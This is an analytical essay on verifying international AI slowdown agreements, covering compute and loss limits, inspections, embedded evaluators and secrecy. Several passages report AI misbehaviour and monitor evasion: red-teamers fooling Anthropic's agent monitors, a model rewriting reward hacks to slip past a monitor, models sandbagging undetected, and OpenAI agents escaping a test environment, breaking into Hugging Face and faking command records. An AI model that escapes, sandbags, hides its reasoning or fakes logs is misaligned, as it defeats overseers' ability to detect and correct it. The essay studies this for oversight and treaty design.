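Frontier models have advanced since the draft appeared, though their training computation has perhaps grown less than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure is 100 times the MIRI limit. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in 4.2 years at the threefold rate and in 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, and sooner for the models that took less.

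In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. backslashN singled out Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. That correction is fair, but the worry remains because a violator does not need the very best model to do damage.

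### How much a research ban would help

The MIRI draft restricts research largely to slow this drift. Nobody knows how much that would help, but a rough calculation is possible. The upper end of Scher's speculative guess is that criminal penalties would leave 10% of the earlier research effort. If progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion to effort, a threefold yearly gain would become 3⁰·¹, or about 1.12-fold, and a 100-fold gain would take 42 years instead of 4.2. At the sixfold rate, it would take 26 years instead of 2.6. Either might be long enough for a halt that lasts decades. But the assumption of proportionality is probably too optimistic, since the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first and AI systems could do some of their work.

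Limits on computation alone would slow the research much less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the hardware. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed could repeat them in under two hours.

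As Scher noted, about half of the innovations would have fit under a cap of eight H100s or about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still briefly needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading the training of one model over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s, so a hardware cap would have blocked it but a FLOP cap would not have.

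Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, and often only the first demonstration of an idea, so the innovations took more computation than the study counted. However, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save computation, and under a cap they would use less. The study also covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages it omits have since become more important. The computation used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s, and limits on computation would start to slow research. This projection is a weak basis for a treaty because the trend comes from years in which laboratories kept getting more chips.

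*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favorable to an agreement. The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its algorithmic improvements and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold. At small scale, the total gain over the eleven years was therefore less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

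Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The more important was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level, and the researchers extrapolate to 77 times less for the training runs of 2017. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

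If they are right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs. A cap on the size of runs would then slow this apparent progress even without a research ban. At a rate of 1.5-fold a year, holding capability constant for three years would only require lowering a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³.

I would be a mistake to rely on that figure, however.

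The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and a 10²⁴ run is large enough to get most of the transformer's advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because companies were building larger clusters. Under a cap, they would look for methods suited to small runs instead, and Barnett expects much the same. The parties would do better to plan for threefold progress and be ready for sixfold, because it is easier to loosen a limit that turns out too strict than to correct a dangerous model.

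### Limiting what a model can do

A limit on capability would not loosen as algorithms improved, but regulators can test a model's abilities only after training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes a measure based on perplexity that avoids part of this problem. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the model assigns probability *p* to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

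Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms and more computation both lower the loss, so the limit would apply to gains from either. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which partly answers MIRI's complaint that nobody can predict a model's abilities in advance.

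OpenAI has published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Crossing that range would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit once models get close to it.

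Davidmanheim points out that loss per token is not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss. An agreement could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

A more serious problem is that loss reflects only pretraining. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which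 he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Besides loss, he would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether some unusual training methods count as cheating. The three still support the proposal as a start. Their other main concern is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the algorithms, could catch up very quickly.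 A loss limit therefore needs accompanying rules on research almost as much as a FLOP limit does.

If rival states agree to a halt, FLOP is still the better main limit. An inspector can calculate an upper bound on a training run's computation from the number of chips and how long they ran. To check a loss or a capability score, the inspector needs the model itself and has to trust that nobody has disguised its abilities. Capability tests are more useful as a warning that the FLOP limit has become too loose.

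### Limiting inference and research computation

None of these limits would stop a company from running thousands of copies of a finished model as researchers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, its user and the model or data involved. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of the company's computing power to 20%, while customers get 51%.

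Internal inference (running models for the company's own purposes) counts towards the 20% when it supports experiments, data generation or training. So the limit would cover AI systems that do research, which a FLOP threshold misses. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could get round their basic method, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

A percentage limit also loosens over time, because companies keep buying chips. If a company doubled its computing power every year (a hypothetical rate), after two years 20% of its computing power would equal 80% of its original total, more than the 66% it used for capabilities research before the limit. A limit in H100-equivalents would avoid this, though companies would still get more research out of each chip as models became more efficient.

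Deciding what counts as capabilities research is also hard. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that use little computation as negligible. Ignoring those activities makes sense for slowing a large company down, but it is dangerous for a halt, because half of the innovations Barnett studied used little computation.

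Regulators would need to know what companies do now before choosing a threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI systems. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. If other companies did the same, negotiators could use the figures to set a limit on internal inference.

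### The 150-kiloton limit

Scher and colleagues compare their training limits to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. To hinder the development of larger warheads, the treaty banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller tests remained legal, and weapon designers kept learning from them, as AI researchers would from small training runs.

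Compliance with the treaty was hard to measure because each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, which vary with the local rock. In the 1980s, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had measured each other's explosions on site and agreed on stronger verification. They had also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement could include a similar allowance for developers who misjudge the size of a run.

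The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. A FLOP limit would need regular cuts to keep its meaning as algorithms improve, and under the MIRI draft either Washington or Beijing could veto each cut. The parties could avoid this by writing a schedule into the agreement, with the limit falling by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed that progress had been slower. After about four years the ban would reach 10²² FLOP, which sixteen unmonitored H100s can do in 18 days. Inspectors would have little chance of enforcing further cuts unless they could find much smaller clusters.

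## Checking laboratories that have declared their work

Under the MIRI draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal but need advance permission. A company training a small language model on technical manuals with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need about 35 hours on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. Getting permission could take far longer, because the draft sets no deadline for granting it.

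### Permission for one training run

The company would have to use a declared data centre, because nobody may gather 1,000 H100s anywhere else. The US government would already have registered the site. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would give the technical body a register of its chip clusters, and it would update this register at least every 90 days. The register would list the clusters' locations, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers and the connections between the chips. It would not cover the laboratories that use the chips, but Scher expects that high-risk organisations and researchers would have to declare themselves too. An agreement would need such a rule, because a laboratory can do a lot of research before it asks to train anything large.

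The government, not the company, then reports the planned run to the technical body. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff may read the material under supervision, either at the data centre or through a secure system. They can ask for more documents and refuse the run if they see too little. They could not read everything, so they would have to check samples and rely on software for the rest. By a common rule of thumb, a run of this size would train a model with 20 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens of text, which would take one person nearly 7,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

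Inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. This is easy if the company uses a well-known optimiser exactly as published, but engineers often change published methods. If the company's version updates some parameters less often to save memory, one inspector might accept the change as routine and another might reject it as a new technique, because the draft does not specify how closely a method has to match its entry on the list. New ways of choosing or generating training data are even harder to spot, because the inspector may see only the resulting text.

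The run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, have approved it in writing. The draft lets either side refuse or demand changes without giving reasons. A Chinese inspector could therefore delay a 35-hour run for months, perhaps in retaliation for an American delay in Shenzhen. A company in a third country, such as France, would be worse off because it would also need both powers' consent, while its government would have no say over runs in California or Shenzhen. The drafters could add a deadline, but they would have to decide whether a missed deadline counted as approval or refusal. The technical body may presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, which might spare some laboratories the wait.

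Once training starts, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, including the final one. Its staff could test how capable each copy was. They could also use the copies to check that the company ran the code it submitted, since Article VII lets the technical body rerun declared work. If the company saved a copy every hour, an inspector could start from one copy, run the declared code for an hour and see whether the result matched the next copy. If the company had secretly used different code for seven hours of a 35-hour run, rerunning five hours chosen at random would catch it about 70% of the time, assuming that every hour run with different code failed the test. This would take a seventh of the computing used in the original run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that honest results may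 match only approximately and that a developer might forge results, so inspectors would need further tests.

If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order the company to pause the training run until the body considers it safe to continue. But tests that took two days would finish after the training did, and Article IV gives the body no similar power to stop anyone from using a finished model. The body could avoid this problem by making the company stop at agreed points and wait for test results.

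A bigger weakness is that the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause order against a company in California. China's best chance to stop the run therefore comes before it starts, when a Chinese inspector can refuse to sign. This gives both countries a reason to be slow and suspicious with approvals.

### Checks on everyday research

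Requiring permission for large runs would leave small experiments unchecked. Several of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue would apply to a declared laboratory year-round.

Article IX of the draft lets the United States and China place resident auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. An auditor who works there every day can question engineers, attend meetings and notice when a team's work does not fit its stated project. But one person cannot follow thousands of employees, and someone who wants to break the rules can do so outside the office.

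AI companies have begun to host outside assessors, though for safety rather than arms control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw was very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who saw only documents would probably have missed it.

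Access has grown since then. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Resident auditors therefore now work in companies that want them, but none of these arrangements involves auditors from a rival government or a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

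Software can read far more than an auditor can. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen all the code at a high-risk laboratory, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. The AI could flag an unfamiliar training method, but it would miss one that engineers kept off the company's systems. Companies already sell AI tools that look for bugs and security flaws in code, and developers could adapt some of them for this purpose.

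Such a tool would have to resist deception, which is hard now. METR found that basic tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when the monitor was warned about the attack. In another test that Charnock and colleagues describe, Anthropic's monitoring reliably caught about 90% of known cases in which a model had cheated to earn rewards in training. Anthropic then let a model read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite the cheating repeatedly, and about 40% of the cases fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically harsh, but a laboratory that learned why the reviewer had flagged its code could do much the same. For now, AI review is good enough to choose what people should look at, but not to clear a laboratory of suspicion.

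A laboratory could also register its research plans in advance. Reviewers would catch honest mistakes early, and a researcher who did unregistered work could not easily claim ignorance of the rules. But nobody can reliably predict what a project will discover, and a violator would not register a forbidden project. Ethics boards already review plans for research on human subjects, so governments could start with ordinary staff and paperwork. The process would be slow until they automated part of it.

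Reviewers who check results before publication have an easier job because they can judge what the researchers actually found. They can stop a dangerous method from spreading, which would close a gap in Article VIII. However, the researchers would still know the method, and reviewers see only what the laboratory submits. Computer scientists who work partly in public, for instance in open code repositories, would have to keep high-risk work private until reviewers cleared it. Governments could introduce this review now if they found enough people who understood the field.

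An even less expensive check would be to have five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts and risk criminal penalties for false statements. A signature proves little by itself, but a violator would have to find at least five people willing to risk prison or hide the research from those who sign. Scher thinks the method would be easy to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A government with a secret project could promise the signatories that it would never prosecute them.

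As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors also need to know what people ask those systems to do. A classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, could check prompts, answers and tool use for signs of forbidden work. AI companies already use classifiers to catch other kinds of misuse. Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list, but expects it to be very hard to prove to an outside inspector that the classifier covers everything. Users could disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that someone could do it on an unmonitored cluster.

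Classifiers would work better if they could read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors caught an average of 80% of AI agents' misbehaviour when they could read the agents' reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not. This advantage may shrink, because OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6, at completing tasks without writing its reasoning down.

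Even with little access to the laboratories, inspectors could also compare models trained with the same amount of computation and look for unexplained gains in capability, a possible sign of forbidden research. But better prompts might also explain a gain, and researchers cannot predict precisely how capable a model should be for a given amount of computation.

Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could evade even monitors built to detect underperformance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Outside groups can run capability tests today, but Scher would treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

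### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes opening entire companies to inspectors. Officials from the United States and China would enter offices and data centres and question staff. They would also get read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, which is roughly what a company's chief information security officer can see. Inspectors could use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trusted more, to search the records for possible violations.

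With that access, inspectors could enforce quite detailed limits. They would look first at the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what each was for, to stop AI systems from doing AI research on their own. They could limit how long agents worked without supervision and stop them from starting training runs. They could also measure how much a model improved after pretraining, and examine the datasets to see which skills the company was trying to develop. The governments might then allow progress in medicine but not in general computer use.

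The authors think that checking declared laboratories needs no new technology because AI companies already record so much. They claim that most of these companies save employees' screens and keystrokes as training data, and that companies constantly log experiments to track computing power. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. The authors also think governments would not have to wait for devices that protect trade secrets, because foreign spies can steal those secrets anyway. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, and the authors see no reason inspectors could not check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

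The comparison with warheads is weak because an inspector can count warheads directly, while a log is only the company's own record of events. Such records can have large gaps even when the company is not trying to deceive anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests, although OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' activity.

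METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had used techniques for faking their command records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The visit grew from two days to six. The investigators had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools that were often unreliable. Their investigation covered a single incident at a cooperating company, whereas whole-lab inspectors would have to monitor everything at every frontier company, some of which might have edited their logs beforehand.

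Starting with the largest jobs is a sensible way to find a big training run or thousands of AI agents at work, but it would also miss small experiments like those Barnett studied.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports part of the authors' claim, since it rates on-site inspection as usable today, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. The framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible. Whole-lab inspection could probably begin soon and would make it hard for a large company to race ahead openly. If a government were helping its company to cheat, inspectors would be much less likely to detect it than the authors suggest.

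### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues designed their system for harder conditions, assuming that a state may be determined to hide its violations and that neither side will reveal its secrets. Inspectors would have to establish that a laboratory did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else and that no hidden data centres exist. A violator would attack whichever check was weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four points alone.

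| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips produce signed records of the programs they run | Existing features are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that passes between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Measurement errors can hide small violations |
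| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Combining the layers helps because they fail for different reasons. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it in only one case in 64. Real layers would be less independent, since a small, loyal and well-guarded team might defeat the whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at once.

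The layers that depend on chips and sensors are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Hardware security has a mixed record at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. Engineers could attach sensors to existing chips, but precise measurements might require one for every chip, or millions in total. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, though they would weaken as AI systems replaced the employees who might reveal violations.

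The design is also meant for much larger projects than the California run. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of full speed would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 80 times the size of the California run and four times the MIRI draft's normal limit. It would be hard to detect a run as small as the California one with power meters. At the same speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a 1% measurement error could hide six runs of that size (5 × 10²² FLOP each).

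The parties could use both designs. According to AI Frontiers, whole-lab inspection would allow time to develop more sophisticated methods, and Baker and colleagues think people could provide some assurance at short notice. An agreement could begin with resident inspectors who read the company's logs, and later add sensors, whose readings the inspectors could compare with the logs.

### Who would inspect

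Most proposals need on-site inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and seven include them. The parties could send their own officials to inspect each other, or a joint organisation could employ the inspectors.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for patterns in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, using an Uppsala University database that covers 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties' own inspectors carried out the verification 95% of the time. In treaties among many countries, inspectors from an organisation did so 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties.

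Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors to check each other. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs about 100 international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

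Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political. The data support this only in part. More than half of the mechanisms in treaties among many countries did not use such inspectors, and the database records how often governments chose an arrangement but not how well it detected violations.

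Organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people to investigate anomalies and visit the most important sites. This approach would work better for large data centres than for small experiments, which barely affect such data.

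The MIRI draft combines the two models. A joint technical body reviews the code and data, but American and Chinese inspectors can refuse a run. This suits two rivals who would not trust anyone else to decide. The other parties would have to trust the two countries on many points, unless the technical body hired enough of its staff from elsewhere.

AI inspectors will be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s. The parties could easily afford that, but it would be harder to persuade governments to pay AI inspectors four to six times as much as nuclear inspectors.

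High pay would not keep the inspectors' knowledge up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997. The OPCW loses experienced inspectors because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would lose people just as often, but inspectors who stayed too long without doing research might no longer recognise a new method.

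The best-qualified people tend to have ties to the companies. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company. Many people gain that expertise at frontier companies, which usually pay them partly in equity. Charnock and colleagues add that few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take staff away from other testing and research. Inspectors might also go easy on a company that could hire them later. A possible remedy is a rule like the American one that stops certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised until a year has passed.

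A halt would ease the shortage, because companies could no longer offer frontier work and many researchers would need jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. The technical body could similarly hire former AI researchers, as long as it did not send them to inspect their old colleagues. If research only slowed down, companies would keep competing for these researchers.

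### Signs that the checks are failing

Late approvals would probably be the first sign of trouble. The technical body could publish how long American inspectors take to approve Chinese runs, and Chinese inspectors American ones. If both delays grew together, the inspectors would probably be retaliating against each other. Monitors at declared data centres might also notice a growing number of runs just below 10²² FLOP, as companies split up their work to avoid needing approval.

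Incomplete logs are more dangerous, because even a small gap can hide a lot of computation. If the logs of a cluster with 1,000 H100s left out 10% of its chip time, the owner could complete a secret run of 5 × 10²² FLOP about every two weeks. Inspectors should compare the logged chip time with the electricity that the data centre used. They should worry most if the gaps mostly involve one team, or if missing records turn up only after someone asks for them.

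A laboratory could also let inspectors in and then ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The technical body could count how often each laboratory refuses an access request and how many recommendations it leaves unanswered. Charnock and colleagues would require the company to explain each refusal to the evaluator.

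Reviewers who cannot judge novelty are harder to notice, because someone who approves everything looks efficient. The technical body could ask outside researchers to disguise new methods as approved ones, slip these into the queue and count how many the reviewers caught. It would have to repeat this test whenever it changed its review software. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it occasionally updates its monitoring filters without measuring how this affects the share of cases they catch. Reviewers might also reject whatever they did not recognise. The approved list would then stop growing, and laboratories with harmless new methods would have more reason to hide them.

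## Protecting secrets during inspection

A Chinese inspector who read the code for an American training run would learn how the company trains its models, whether or not the run was legal. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have helped with the doubtful cases but also created opportunities for spying. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal. Daley (2026) fears in *Proving the Negative* that an AI agreement could fail in a similar way, even with good monitoring technology.

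### Why access exposes secrets

Daley starts from the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of a rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If inspections would expose too much, a state may prefer no agreement, even when both sides would gain from restraint. The problem is worst when satellites and other outside monitoring are not enough and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and prohibited work could happen side by side.

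Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections expose secrets more with some technologies than with others. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable commercial processes. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international inspection. The United States rejected one proposed method because it might expose proprietary information, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Daley says disputes over biodefence and export controls also hurt the negotiations.

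An AI data centre is easy to recognise, but its work is hard to classify. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, contrasts AI clusters with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use, because the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. To confirm that a laboratory's training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what program they ran. A competitor who saw the answers would also learn how the laboratory organises its most valuable process.

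Answering the same questions at a military computing site could get people killed. Suppose an army uses 5,000 chips to analyse satellite images. An inspector who learned how those chips were connected and used could work out how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a war and where the bottlenecks were. Even the site's address, which the MIRI draft's register would include, would help an enemy choose targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the transparency-security trade-off. The board considers it most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

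### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. The inspectors are then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better AI monitoring software can make an agreement harder to reach, because software that could find a secret training run in sparse data could also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. For example, regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Governments also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from records that a rival has kept.

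Technical evidence cannot fully settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but supporters replied that it would be difficult and the state might be caught. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

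The loop is plausible but has not been measured, and states have sometimes escaped it. The American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk only had to recognise a missile as it left the gate, so they could do their job without learning everything that happened inside. Daley wants AI inspections to have the same property, which he calls filterability. Each check should produce a finding about compliance that is separate from other information about the site, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

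The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers much weaker protection. Article X tells the inspecting organisation to take precautions with commercial and state secrets, and Article IX asks for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. A government would have to trust the inspectors to do this. Daley would have the technical body specify in advance what each method could reveal, then test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He would also have a panel that both sides trust test the alleged ways of cheating, so that demands for more access rested on evidence. He expects these measures only to slow the loop, since national spy agencies would still combine what they learned with their other sources.

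### Do the secrets leak anyway?

AI Frontiers, which proposed opening whole companies to inspectors, argues the fear of losing trade secrets is exaggerated. Employees often change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign government could also bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. If rivals can already steal the secrets, inspections would not reveal much more.

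AI Frontiers suggests that secrets flow freely, and for general knowledge this is probably right. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in both countries probably know the industry's general technical metrics already. But a thief usually gets only part of what a company knows and runs some risk of being caught, while an inspector with access to all its messages and code would legally get a complete, current copy. Chinese companies also remain months behind, which would be odd if secrets flowed as freely as AI Frontiers suggests, though a shortage of chips may explain much of the gap.

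Inspectors with access to a whole lab would also see where a company's defences are weak, the kind of exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman. A rival could use that knowledge to steal a finished model's parameters and run the model immediately. The argument that foreign spies may already be inside applies only to companies, since no defence ministry is likely to open its computers on those grounds.

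### Fingerprints and random re-running

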